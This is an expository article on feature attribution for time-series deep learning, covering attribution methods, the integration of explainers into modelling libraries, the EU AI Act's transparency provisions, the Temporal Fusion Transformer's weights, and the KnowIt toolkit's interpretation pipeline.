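# Feature attribution as a built-in part of time-series deep learning toolkits

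## What does it mean to attribute a prediction to past readings?

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input value contributed to it. When a model forecasts a time series, which is a record of measurements in time order, the inputs are past readings, and the scores show how far each one moved the forecast up or down. Several software libraries for time-series modelling now include code for computing these scores, alongside the code that prepares the data and trains the model.

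Hospitals, banks, power companies and weather services all keep records of this kind, and many use deep neural networks to forecast or classify them. These networks apply many layers of simple arithmetic, and training adjusts their numerical weights until the outputs fit past data. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, mention storm forecasts that authorities use to decide on evacuations. An official making that decision has good reason to ask whether a forecast rests on this morning's fall in air pressure or on one faulty sensor, and the forecast alone doesn't show which.

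### From a series to a grid of inputs

A multivariate time series records several variables at once, such as temperature and wind speed. Each moment of recording is a time step. A model usually predicts from a fixed-length block of recent time steps, called the input window. The horizon is how far ahead it forecasts.

*KnowIt* (Theunissen, Rabe et al., 2026), which presents a Python toolkit of the same name, describes a model that predicts the temperature six hours ahead from the last three hourly readings of temperature and wind speed. These readings form the model's input window, a grid with three rows, one for each time step, and two columns, one for each variable. Wind speed is a covariate, a variable that the model reads but does not forecast.

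The grid's six cells are six inputs, so each output has six scores. At 3 p.m., the model uses the values from 1, 2 and 3 p.m. to make a forecast for 9 p.m. An hour later, the window has moved down one row and the forecast is for 10 p.m. The 3 p.m. temperature therefore appears in three successive windows, in a different row each time, and may get a different score in each, because a score always applies to a specific pair of reading and prediction.

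The number of scores grows with the number of inputs and outputs. If the same model forecast each of the next six hours, its six outputs would bring the attribution to 36 scores. A model that reads a week of hourly values for ten variables has 1,680 inputs, so explaining its forecasts for each of the next 24 hours takes 40,320 scores. Theunissen and colleagues warn that explanations over many variables and time steps can themselves become uninterpretable, so users need further tools to understand them.

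Classification works the same way, except that the output is a score for a class, such as "abnormal heartbeat". *TimeSliver* (2026) defines a time point's attribution as positive if the point pushes the model towards the class it predicted, and negative if the point pushes the model away from that class.

### Why the weights do not answer the question

Some models need no special attribution method. A linear model of the temperature example would multiply each of the six readings by a fixed weight and add up the results. If the latest temperature has a weight of 0.5 and is 18 °C, while the average reading is 14 °C, it raises the forecast by 0.5 × 4 = 2 degrees compared with an average reading. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give this product of the weight and the difference from the average as the attribution for a linear model with independent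 inputs.

A deep network also consists of weights you can inspect, but they are hard to interpret, partly because there are so many. Molnar points out in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, that a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, too many for a human to follow a reading through. Even a small network would be hard to interpret, because it applies non-linear functions between the multiplications, and these make the effect of one reading depend on the others. For example, the network might have learned that wind lowers the evening temperature after a warm afternoon but makes no difference after a cold one, in which case no single weight represents the effect of wind.

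Two networks can also have different weights and still give the same output for every input, and which one a user gets depends on chance in training. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) conclude in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that the attributions should be identical for both, because the credit for an output should not depend on how the function is implemented.

De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment*, distinguish structural opacity, which concerns how the computation runs, from semantic opacity, which is the lack of any match between the steps of the computation and the concepts an expert uses. Their example is an engineer whose model predicts equipment failure from a temperature sensor. The engineer reasons about overheating, accumulated thermal stress and wear, but the network's internal states correspond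 to none of these. Feature attribution bypasses the internal states and connects the output directly to the sensor readings. The engineer can use it to learn which hours mattered, but it does not supply the missing concept of thermal stress, and De Felice and colleagues consider this a serious weakness of the whole approach.

### Explaining a finished model, or building one that needs no explaining

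Most attribution methods are post-hoc, meaning they are applied to a trained model without changing it. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, with linear regression and small decision trees as the standard examples. Among deep time-series models, N-BEATS can build its forecast from explicit parts such as a trend and a seasonal pattern, and prototype networks explain an output by showing similar training examples.

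Many people would add attention to this list, but whether attention weights explain a model's output is disputed. An attention layer computes weights over the time steps and uses them to mix information from those steps. Zhao and colleagues class attention models as inherently interpretable, assuming that a larger weight means a more important time step. De Felice and colleagues reject that assumption, citing several studies which found that attention weights are not in general a reliable account of how a model reached its output. One reason is that attention usually operates on internal representations, where the representation of one time step may already contain information from others.

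A model that is interpretable by design has to stay within a restricted form. A post-hoc explanation requires extra computation after the prediction and is itself a kind of estimate that can be wrong about the model, but it leaves the choice of model free. Molnar regards this flexibility as the biggest strength of methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs, because one can replace the model and keep the same form of explanation.

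"Built-in" attribution can mean only that the attribution function ships with the modelling library. The networks trained with such a library remain as opaque as before, and the explanations are still post-hoc.

### Baseline and additivity

Saying that a reading contributed two degrees to a prediction requires a comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues start from how people assign blame. When people call something a cause, they at least implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. A network with six inputs cannot run on five, so leaving out a reading has to mean replacing it with some other value. The baseline is the reference input that supplies these values. Formally, they define an attribution as a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, one for each input value, that depends on the function $f$ that the network computes, the input $x$ and the baseline $x'$.

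*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists a window of zeros, the average of the data, and samples from the training set as common baselines. The choice matters because zero means different things in different data. It is a black pixel in a black-and-white image but an ordinary winter reading in a series of temperatures in °C.

Most of the methods in use also aim at additivity, or completeness, which is the requirement that the scores account for the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction:

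$$a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n = f(x) - f(x')$$

Suppose that in the temperature example the model forecasts 17.0 °C for the actual window and 14.0 °C for the baseline window. The six scores then have to add up to 3.0 degrees. With invented numbers, an attribution might look like this:

| Time step | Temperature | Wind speed |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours ago | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| One hour ago | +0.7 | −0.2 |
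| Now | +2.6 | −0.4 |

The scores are in degrees, the unit of the output, even in the wind column. Because they are additive, one can sum them by column or by row. The three temperature readings raised the forecast by 3.7 degrees, and the three wind readings lowered it by 0.7. The current hour's readings account for 2.2 degrees of the 3.0-degree net increase. Sundararajan and colleagues consider additivity especially desirable when people use the output as a quantity, as with an insurance premium, and people use temperature forecasts this way too.

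### One prediction and many

The table above is a local explanation: it concerns one forecast, made at one moment. Local explanations are good for looking into odd cases, and Molnar suggests starting with the prediction that has the largest error. Someone who wants to know whether the model uses wind speed at all needs a global measure, and the usual one comes from the local scores. The user computes attributions for $m$ predictions, drops the signs and takes the average for each input $j$:

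$$I_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |a_{ij}|$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the score of input $j$ in prediction $i$. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) used this average magnitude to rank the inputs of models built from decision trees. In KnowIt, users can combine absolute scores over several predictions, and over time steps or ranges of a variable's values.

Dropping the signs is necessary because opposite effects can cancel in an average. If the latest temperature adds two degrees to the forecast on a warm afternoon and subtracts two on a cold morning, its average effect is zero, although the reading mattered both times. The average of the absolute values is two, but a ranking based on it doesn't show the direction of the effect. *$\phi$-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proves that an input can have the highest importance while the best straight-line summary of its effect is flat. A model of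 electricity demand could easily behave like this if both heat and cold raise its forecast. Temperature would rank first, but "higher temperature means higher demand" would describe the model poorly.

Both the local scores and the averages describe what one trained model does with its inputs; they are not findings about the weather or electricity use. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that this holds even for a perfectly accurate explanation of a perfectly accurate model, and that any claim about how the world works therefore needs evidence from elsewhere.

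### A model with two readings

Additivity fixes the total of the scores but barely constrains how that total is divided. In the temperature example, six scores have to satisfy one equation, so infinitely many sets of scores would add up to 3.0 degrees. With a much smaller model, we can see why the division matters and do every calculation by hand.

Let the model read two recent values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and output the larger one:

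$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$$

Many deep networks do the same in their max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest of a group of values. Suppose the readings are $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, and the baseline is 0 for both. The output is 3 and the baseline output is 0, so the two scores must add up to 3.

One could argue that the first reading deserves all the credit, because the output equals that reading and doesn't change if the second drops to 0. But if the first reading drops to 0, the output only falls from 3 to 2, because the second reading is now the larger. Removing each reading in turn therefore gives them credits of 1 and 0, which leaves 2 of the 3 units unassigned. An equally natural method is to start at the baseline and add each reading on its own. The first raises the output to 3 and the second raises it to 2, so this method assigns 5 units of credit when there are only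 3 to assign.

Lundberg and Lee put a puzzle of the same form to 52 people. Three men take a quiz and together earn a dollar for each question their best player answers correctly. They get 5, 4 and 0 right, so they earn five dollars. The participants had to divide the credit among the men. Shapley values do this by averaging each player's effect over all orders in which the players could join. Lundberg and Lee report that the most common answer was much closer to the Shapley values than to those of the rival methods they tested. This is some evidence about what people find fair, although it comes from the inventors of a method based on Shapley values.

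Sundararajan and colleagues considered the opposite case, a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0. Their method, integrated gradients, sums the model's gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. It attributes the whole output of 1 to the input that equals 1, while Shapley values attribute one half to each input. Both sets of scores add up to the output, and Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either. Sarpong and Commey similarly think that, when explanations disagree, it usually makes little sense to ask which is correct before deciding which properties the scores should have.

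If the output is the larger of two readings, 3 and 2, how much of that output should be attributed to each reading? This question is worth answering before seeing what the methods return.

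## Why build attribution into the modelling library?

Attribution methods differ in how much credit they give each of the two readings, but none of them has to be part of the library that trained the model. A separate program can compute the scores if it has the model, the input and something to compare the input with. Someone has to write and maintain an attribution function, so a modelling library needs a reason to include one.

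### What people want the explanations for

Theunissen and colleagues, who built KnowIt, say interpretability matters most where a high-risk application may require it, where it can help to check a model for bias, and where it can reveal unexpected patterns in the data. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, add that explanations help developers find "Clever Hans" effects, in which a model can get good results from a cue unrelated to the task. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

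In high-risk uses, users can discard a forecast if its explanation reveals a faulty sensor, but a wrong explanation could lead them to trust a bad forecast.

Detecting bias is a weaker argument for building in attribution, because attribution can only score the inputs the model receives. If a bank removes ethnicity from its data and keeps the postcode, ethnicity gets no score, although the model may still treat ethnic groups differently through the postcode. To find out, the bank has to compare outcomes between the groups.

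Hertel and colleagues found an unexpected pattern in their model of electricity demand in south-west Germany that error figures alone would not have shown. In two December forecasts, the holiday variable raised the forecast on ordinary weekdays. Holidays reduce demand, so one would expect the variable to lower the forecast on holidays and have little effect on other days. The researchers think the model had come to treat low demand as normal for December and working days as the exception.

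Users ask for attribution in the library itself, although all of this would be just as useful if the scores came from a separate program. In March 2025, a user of the forecasting library NeuralForecast asked on the forum of its developer, Nixtla, whether feature importance was planned for one of the models (Bottema, 2025). The reply was that SHAP values for all models were on the roadmap. In May another user asked for news, and Nixtla could not give a date because other work came first. Two users are weak evidence of demand, but the SHAP method was eight years old by then, so they lacked a version that worked with their library.

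### Preparing the data a second time

The main obstacle for such users is data preparation. Before a series reaches the network, the library scales the values, cuts them into windows, pads the windows that are too short, and separates covariates with known future values, such as the day of the week, from those without. It also keeps track of which output belongs to which forecast hour. An attribution method runs the model many times, and each run needs inputs prepared in exactly the same way.

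Attribution code written outside the library can get the scaling wrong without raising an error. Suppose the training temperatures had an average of 14 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C, and the library converted each reading to its distance from the average in standard deviations. A reading of 18 °C then enters the network as 1. If the user's own attribution code passes in the raw 18, the network treats it as 86 °C, and the user still gets a forecast and a full set of scores. The scores also need converting into the units of the forecast. In the plots by Hertel and colleagues, a score of 1 stands for about 1,550 megawatts.

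Mistakes in the other steps are equally hard to notice. If the window is one row off, the code assigns every score to the wrong hour. If the code doesn't account for padding, the filler values get scores as though they were real measurements.

The PyTorch forum post *Feature attribution for darts model* attempts to do all this by hand for the Darts library's version of TiDE, a neural forecasting model. It uses a method in Captum, the general attribution library for PyTorch, that replaces inputs one at a time and records how the output changes. Most of the code deals with getting data into and out of the model. It extracts the network from Darts, uses a private Darts function that could change in any release, and unpacks each batch into the past values of the target and five kinds of covariate data. It also calls two helper functions that the post doesn't define, so the code can't run as posted.

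The code has subtler problems as well:

- Captum returns the scores for all series and all forecast hours in one long list, and the code splits this list by the batch size that the user chose. Suppose the user explains ten series in batches of four, each with a 24-hour forecast. The last batch has only two series, which gives 48 sets of scores. The code divides them into four groups of 12 and returns 12 rows of results for 10 series, without an error message.
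- It adds up the scores over all forecast hours with their signs, so opposite effects on the morning and evening forecasts cancel out.
- The model is probabilistic, so the code draws random samples from each forecast and takes the median. It draws new samples every time it replaces an input, and some of the change it measures is therefore chance.

The author ends by asking whether gradient-based methods can work on a model that outputs many time steps. They can if the user explains one output at a time, because a gradient describes how a single number changes. But random sampling normally blocks gradients, so this code would also need a different output to explain.

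This is the best argument for integration, although one forum post can't show how common such mistakes are. KnowIt avoids the duplication by using the same prepared dataset for training and interpretation. One risk of sharing code is that an error in the preparation affects both the model and the explanation, which will still look consistent with each other.

### The case for separate explainers

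Höllig, Kulbach and Thoma (2023) agree that general libraries such as Captum suit time series poorly, because neighbouring readings depend on each other and people can't take in a plotted series at a glance as they can a photograph. They built *TSInterpret*, a separate library of post-hoc explanation methods for time-series classifiers.

This way, a hospital can explain a classifier it trained years ago with another tool without rebuilding it, and a researcher can use one method on models from several libraries. Höllig and colleagues also point out that users have different needs. An engineer may want attributions, while a doctor may prefer a counterfactual, which is a similar series that the model would classify differently. If every modelling library had to supply all of these explanations itself, many people would write the same code. Built-in explanations can also be narrow. Unit8, the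 company behind Darts, documents an explainer that accepts only one kind of model.

On the other hand, some attribution methods need the model to be trained in a particular way, and a separate explainer can't change how a model was trained. Hertel and colleagues hid parts of the input while training their Transformer-based model, SHAPformer, so that it could forecast with inputs missing and wouldn't need replacement values when computing Shapley values. Explaining one electricity-demand forecast took 0.6 seconds, compared with 484 seconds for a standard estimation method on an ordinary Transformer. Part of the speedup came from scoring inputs in groups. However, training took longer, at 3.5 hours instead of about 16 minutes.

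The two positions are compatible for most methods. KnowIt prepares the data and uses Captum to calculate the scores. It adds a maintained connection between the two steps, which is a modest thing to build but is what the forum poster was missing.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Hertel and colleagues also appeal to regulation, writing that the European Union's AI Act mandates transparency for applications involving humans or critical infrastructure, such as energy systems. They add that complying does not always require explanation methods. The text of the Act supports this second claim better than the first.

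Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk AI systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions. The article requires "an appropriate type and degree of transparency" but does not prescribe attribution or any other technique. The appliedAI Institute, in *Transparency and Provision of Information*, lists explainability techniques among the practices that can help developers comply. Attribution could therefore be part of the evidence of compliance, but a simple model with good documentation might do as well.

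Many forecasting models will not be high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act is exhaustive and that a system's intended purpose decides whether it is on the list. The list covers AI in electricity supply only when it serves as a safety component. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to narrow that term. A safety component must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, and systems meant solely for performance optimisation or service efficiency do not count. A demand forecast used to buy tomorrow's electricity would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, while a forecast meant to warn of dangerous overloads could fall within them, even if the same model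 produced both.

Article 86 comes closer to a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article excludes critical infrastructure, so it does not support the energy example.

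Article 86 of the EU AI Act could matter for a bank that scores loan applicants from their monthly account balances, because the Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. Attribution could show the bank which months lowered an applicant's score. It would not show how the loan officer used the score, which the applicant also has a right to know. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already grants the right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court read existing data-protection law as covering the reasons for a particular result.

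The Omnibus postponed some of these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the amended Article 113, the sections containing Article 13 apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under EU product-safety law. Article 86 is in a different chapter and has applied since 2 August 2026. But it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear what anyone can demand under it before then.

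### Choosing a readable model instead

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to both built-in and separate explainers, arguing that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models they can read directly.

Rudin argues that explanations must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the model completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If it is right 90% of the time, the user can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong. This argument is aimed at explanations that use a second, simpler model to imitate the first. Integrated gradients and similar methods calculate their scores from the network itself, so it applies to them less directly.

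Rudin also argues that an explanation can leave out too much to be useful, and this argument applies fully to attribution. Rudin shows an image classifier's heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog, and the two maps look essentially the same. They show where the important pixels are but not how the network used them. Similarly, the attribution scores for a heart recording could highlight the same two seconds for two different diagnoses.

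The disagreement is mostly about accuracy. If readable models forecast as well as deep networks, there is little reason to settle for deep networks with explanations of any kind. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with meaningful features. In a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The real improvements came from interpreting the results and then correcting the data.

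The comparison by Hertel and colleagues suggests the opposite for time series. On hourly electricity demand, linear regression had a typical error of 554 megawatts, compared with 263 for an ordinary Transformer. On electricity prices, the Transformer's error was only 11% lower. Rudin could fairly reply that a single comparison on fixed data leaves out the refinement that helped in New York, and that an expert could surely build a readable model more accurate than plain linear regression. Still, the figures show roughly how much accuracy a user loses by picking the simplest model and not refining it.

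Rudin also complains that machine-learning toolkits offer little support for interpretable methods. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. A convenient attribution function could make this worse by removing a reason to try. A library could counter that by fitting an interpretable model alongside the deep one and reporting the error of each, so users can see how much accuracy the deep model adds.

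### Weights inside the Temporal Fusion Transformer

In *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019) present the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), a model designed to forecast accurately and to produce importance weights as it runs. They distrusted post-hoc methods such as SHAP for time series because, in their usual form, these methods ignore the order of the readings.

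At each time step $t$, the TFT turns every variable $j$ into a vector $\tilde{\xi}_t^{(j)}$. A small sub-network calculates a selection weight $v_t^{(j)}$ for each variable, and the model passes on only the weighted sum:

$$\tilde{\xi}_t = \sum_j v_t^{(j)}\,\tilde{\xi}_t^{(j)}$$

Past inputs, future inputs and fixed properties, such as which shop a series comes from, each have their own set of positive weights that add up to one. In a model of grocery sales, past sales had the largest median weight among the past inputs (0.32), and national holidays had the largest among the future inputs (0.22).

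In the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), a recurrent layer carries information from one time step to the next, and an attention layer then assigns weights to the time steps. Attention usually has several parallel "heads", each of which transforms the data differently. Lim and colleagues note that, because of these differences, the weights alone indicate little about importance. The TFT's heads all share one transformation, so averaging their weights makes sense. On electricity-use data, the averaged weights peaked at daily intervals, as one would expect.

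These results are plausible, but a variable's selection weight doesn't measure how much it contributed to the forecast. For example, if each vector is simplified to a single number, temperature might have a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.5, while wind speed has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 6. Temperature then adds 0.4 to the sum and wind speed adds 1.2, three times as much with a quarter of the weight. Later layers can amplify or cancel either one. The weights are also never negative, so they can't show whether wind speed raised or lowered the forecast.

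Results from Lim and colleagues illustrate the same point. Three of their four datasets had only one fixed property, and its weight was exactly 1.000 in each. Because the weights must add up to one, a single input always gets a weight of one, whether or not it affects the forecast.

Like other models with attention, the TFT mixes information between time steps, which makes its attention weights hard to interpret. As *What went wrong and when?* (2020) points out for recurrent models, the weights don't belong directly to individual observations, so a peak at 3 p.m. yesterday may partly reflect earlier hours.

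Researchers still use the weights as importance scores. *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025), a study of river flow, ranks precipitation first and solar radiation second, and notes that temperature matters little by comparison. But solar radiation and temperature tend to rise together, so a model could put its weight on either, and a low weight for temperature doesn't show that temperature is irrelevant to river flow. *Accelerated surrogate dynamics for dynamical, stochastic system evolution* (2026) also presents the selection weights as a way to see the relative importance of variables.

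Hertel and colleagues tested the weights on artificial data. They generated a series from known rules, added two covariates of pure noise, and calculated how important each variable should be. They also measured how much the importance scores for real electricity demand varied when they trained the same model five times. The table gives both results in percentage points. KernelSHAP, PermutationSHAP and WindowSHAP are ways of estimating Shapley values, here applied to an ordinary Transformer.

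| Method | Average error on artificial data | Variation between training runs |
|---|---|---|
| TFT weights | 8.04 | 5.57 |
| KernelSHAP | 11.09 | 0.50 |
| PermutationSHAP | 7.98 | 0.75 |
| WindowSHAP | 5.41 | 0.40 |
| SHAPformer | 1.64 | 1.60 |

The TFT weights had about the same error as PermutationSHAP and less than KernelSHAP, so the error column is weak evidence that attribution beats built-in weights. The test also favours Shapley methods, because the "true" importance is a Shapley calculation, and the best result belongs to the researchers' own model. The variation between runs is a stronger objection to the built-in weights. Retraining alone shifted the TFT's weights by more than five points on average, and someone who trained it only once could not detect this.

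The TFT is still a reasonable choice of forecasting model, and its weights take almost no computation to obtain. KnowIt includes a version of it among its default networks, and users can explain it with the same attribution functions as the other networks.

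## How does KnowIt make interpretation part of the pipeline?

All of KnowIt's networks take inputs and return outputs in one standard format, so the toolkit can explain a Temporal Fusion Transformer with the same functions it uses for a much simpler network. Theunissen and colleagues, at North-West University in South Africa, first described the toolkit in July 2025 and revised their paper in February 2026. Davel, Lotz and colleagues had already announced the project in a 2023 conference poster, *Knowledge Discovery in Time Series Data*, as a platform for building time-series models, interpreting them, and then interpreting the explanations.

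KnowIt's developers planned to use it for scientific work, such as using data from a motion sensor on a penguin to detect when the bird catches prey, and predicting how the solar wind disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. In such work, the explanation can matter more than the prediction. Researchers who have video of the penguin already know when it caught something, but they might want to learn which movements indicate a catch.

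### From a table of readings to an explanation

KnowIt has three main modules, which handle data, training and interpretation. The user controls all of them through a single Python object.

The data module reads a table with one row per time step and one column per variable. According to KnowIt's *Dataset How-to*, the rows must have time stamps and the user must state the interval between them. An optional column shows which subject each row comes from, so a study of several penguins can keep one bird's data out of training entirely. The module first stores the table without reference to any model, then makes a "prepared dataset" for each modelling task. According to KnowIt's *Data Framework*, the prepared dataset also records how to split, scale, sample and shuffle the data.

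The trainer module takes the prepared dataset and a network definition, and fits the network's weights. It then saves the trained model in a file called a checkpoint, as KnowIt's *Trainer Framework* explains.

The interpreter module loads the checkpoint and takes its inputs from the prepared dataset. Users never pass in readings themselves, so they can't forget to scale them. KnowIt also keeps the checkpoint, the settings and the explanations in one directory, so a user can explain a forecast months later, even if nobody questioned it at the time.

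Users can also add their own networks. KnowIt's *Architecture How-to* requires a script with a PyTorch class that accepts the numbers of time steps and variables in its input and output. The script must list the tasks the network supports and the ranges to search when tuning it. It needs no code for explanations, because the interpreter relies only on the standard format.

### Prediction points and delays

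To define a task, the user chooses which readings go into the model and which values come out, relative to a moment called the prediction point. Theunissen and colleagues write this moment as $t$ and use four whole numbers to place everything else. The input runs from time step $t+a$ to $t+b$, and the output from $t+c$ to $t+d$. If $x_i$ stands for the input variables at time step $i$ and $y_i$ for the output variables, the model learns to turn one matrix into another:

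$$X_{t,a,b}=\begin{bmatrix}x_{t+a}^{T}\\ \vdots\\ x_{t+b}^{T}\end{bmatrix}\quad\longrightarrow\quad Y_{t,c,d}=\begin{bmatrix}y_{t+c}^{T}\\ \vdots\\ y_{t+d}^{T}\end{bmatrix}$$

A delay is a position counted in time steps from the prediction point, and negative delays lie in the past. The model that forecasts temperature six hours ahead from the last three hourly readings has $a=-2$, $b=0$ and $c=d=6$. Other values of these four numbers define different tasks. The delays in the penguin example below are invented.

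| Task | Inputs | Input delays | Output | Output delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast one moment | Temperature, wind speed | −2 to 0 | Temperature | 6 to 6 |
| Forecast several moments | Temperature, wind speed | −2 to 0 | Temperature | 1 to 6 |
| Estimate one variable from others (regression) | x1, x2, x3, x4 | −32 to 0 | x5 | 0 to 0 |
| Classify a moment | Acceleration in three directions | −5 to 5 | Prey caught or not | 0 to 0 |

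In a strict forecast, every input comes before every output, so $b<c$. KnowIt doesn't require this. If the penguin's dive is already over, the model can use the five readings after the moment of interest as well as the five before it. For classification, the output is a single row with one number for each class, and each number can have its own set of scores.

The delays also determine the size of an explanation. With $c_{in}$ input variables, each output value has

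$$(b-a+1)\times c_{in}$$

scores. In their appendix, Theunissen and colleagues give the number of rows as $|a|+|b|+1$, which is right if the window includes the prediction point but too large otherwise. A window from −48 to −24 has 25 rows, while their formula gives 73.

Because the window has a fixed length, each row always has the same delay. KnowIt's *Terminology* accordingly defines an attribution as the estimated importance of one variable at one delay for a particular prediction point. This makes it sensible to average scores over many predictions. In the temperature example, the third row is always the current hour. If a model instead read whole recordings of different lengths, the fortieth row might be the end of one recording and the middle of another, so the average score for that row would mean very little.

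Two features of KnowIt weaken this link between scores and delays. One is stateful training, in which the network carries a memory from one prediction point to the next. Readings from before the window can then affect the output, but the scores cover only readings inside it. The other is a variable-length mode, which KnowIt's code documentation describes for its convolutional network. In this mode, the input and output have the same number of time steps, but that number can differ between series, so users have to align the scores before averaging them.

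### The quick-start example

The example in KnowIt's *Quick Start* uses a practice dataset that comes with the toolkit. The task is to estimate the variable x5 at the prediction point from four other variables at delays −32 to 0. The window has 33 time steps, so each estimate has 33 × 4 = 132 attribution scores. The input and output overlap at delay 0, so the task is regression, not forecasting.

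The user assigns 60% of the data to training, 20% to validation and 20% to evaluation. The network is a multilayer perceptron, trained for at most ten passes through the data. It flattens its 132 inputs into one list and has no built-in representation of time. Because the flattening happens inside the network, the attribution scores still come back as a grid of delays and variables.

After a call that generates predictions for the validation set, the user asks for explanations. This last call needs only the model's name and four settings:

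| Setting | Value in the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| `interpretation_method` | `DeepLift` | The attribution method |
| `interpretation_set` | `valid` | The part of the data to explain, here the validation set |
| `selection` | `random` | How KnowIt picks the prediction points |
| `size` | `100` | How many prediction points it explains |

KnowIt saved the variables, the window and the scaling with the model, so the user doesn't have to repeat them. The call returns 13,200 scores.

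KnowIt's *Interpreter Framework* describes a small hierarchy of Python classes for interpretation. A class that inherits from another gets that class's functions and can add its own. The most general class, `KIInterpreter`, loads the model and keeps the dataset. `FeatureAttribution` inherits from it and adds a function that fetches data points from that dataset. Three classes inherit from `FeatureAttribution`, one for each available method: integrated gradients; DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity for the input with its activity for a baseline; and DeepLiftShap, which averages DeepLIFT scores over several baselines.

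All three use the inherited function both to fetch the inputs and to build their baselines. The baselines therefore come from the user's own data and are on the same scale as the inputs. This is convenient, but it also lets users get a full set of scores without thinking about the baseline.

The hierarchy makes extensions fairly easy. A developer can add another attribution method by subclassing `FeatureAttribution` and writing only the new part. Counterfactuals would need a new branch under `KIInterpreter`, because they are not sets of scores.

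Users have to decide which predictions to explain. The example in KnowIt's *User Options* sets `selection` to `success`, which picks the points where the model performs best. That suits the penguin researchers, who prefer to study the model where it works. It would be a poor choice for someone looking for a faulty sensor, because evidence of the fault is more likely to be in the bad forecasts.

### Testing a suspicious forecast

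KnowIt's *Basics* tutorial better illustrates what the scores are useful for. It uses 69,680 readings from an electricity transformer, taken every 15 minutes. The model is a temporal convolutional network, which slides small filters along the series. It forecasts the temperature of the transformer's oil six hours ahead from the previous six hours of oil temperatures.

This task has two equivalent definitions. The prediction point can be the moment of making the forecast, with inputs at delays −24 to 0 and an output at 24, or the moment being forecast, with inputs at −48 to −24 and an output at 0. The tutorial uses the second definition, so the latest reading available to the model has a delay of −24. Comparing heat maps from two KnowIt models requires knowing which convention each one uses, because the same reading can have a different delay in each.

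The forecasts looked very accurate when plotted over the whole validation set. Zooming in showed that they were close to a copy of the true temperature, shifted later in time. This suggested a naive forecast, in which the model repeats the latest reading. If so, that reading should have by far the highest attribution score.

DeepLIFT gave a different result. The oldest reading, at delay −48, scored consistently higher, while most of the others fluctuated. The tutorial concludes that the suspicion was "not entirely correct" and that the model's forecast depends largely on the temperature 12 hours before the moment it predicts.

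This is a good use of attribution, because it tests a specific guess that the error figures could not confirm or rule out. But the evidence for the new conclusion is weak. `random` selects a random run of *adjacent* prediction points, and 100 points at 15-minute intervals cover only about 25 hours of a validation set that spans about 145 days. Adjacent points make a readable heat map but a poor sample, and the pattern could be different in another week.

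It is also strange for a model to rely more on the oldest reading than on more recent ones. Temperatures 15 minutes apart are nearly equal, so the network could probably have used any of several neighbouring readings with little effect on its accuracy, and retraining might move the high score to another reading. The tutorial does not include two easy checks. One is to measure how far the forecasts lag behind the true temperature, since a copy of the latest reading would be 24 time steps late and a copy of the oldest would be 48 late. The other is to retrain the model without the oldest reading and see whether the error rises.

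### The comparison with other toolkits

Theunissen and colleagues compare KnowIt with nine other open-source Python toolkits for time-series modelling, and find that none of the nine focuses mainly on interpretability. The table shows how they rate the toolkits on interpretability and on support for users' own networks. A "contributor guide" is for people who want to add a network to the toolkit itself.

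| Toolkit | Interpretability | Custom networks |
|---|---|---|
| KnowIt | Primary | Core use |
| NeuralForecast | Secondary | Contributor guide |
| tsai | Secondary | None |
| Flow Forecast | Secondary | None |
| Darts | Secondary | None |
| PyTorch Forecasting | None | User guide |
| GluonTS | None | User guide |
| PyPOTS | None | Contributor guide |
| Merlion | None | Contributor guide |
| AutoTS | None | None |

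Some of the ratings look too harsh. PyTorch Forecasting and GluonTS get "None" for interpretability, but Theunissen and colleagues list both in the text among the toolkits that include intrinsically interpretable models.

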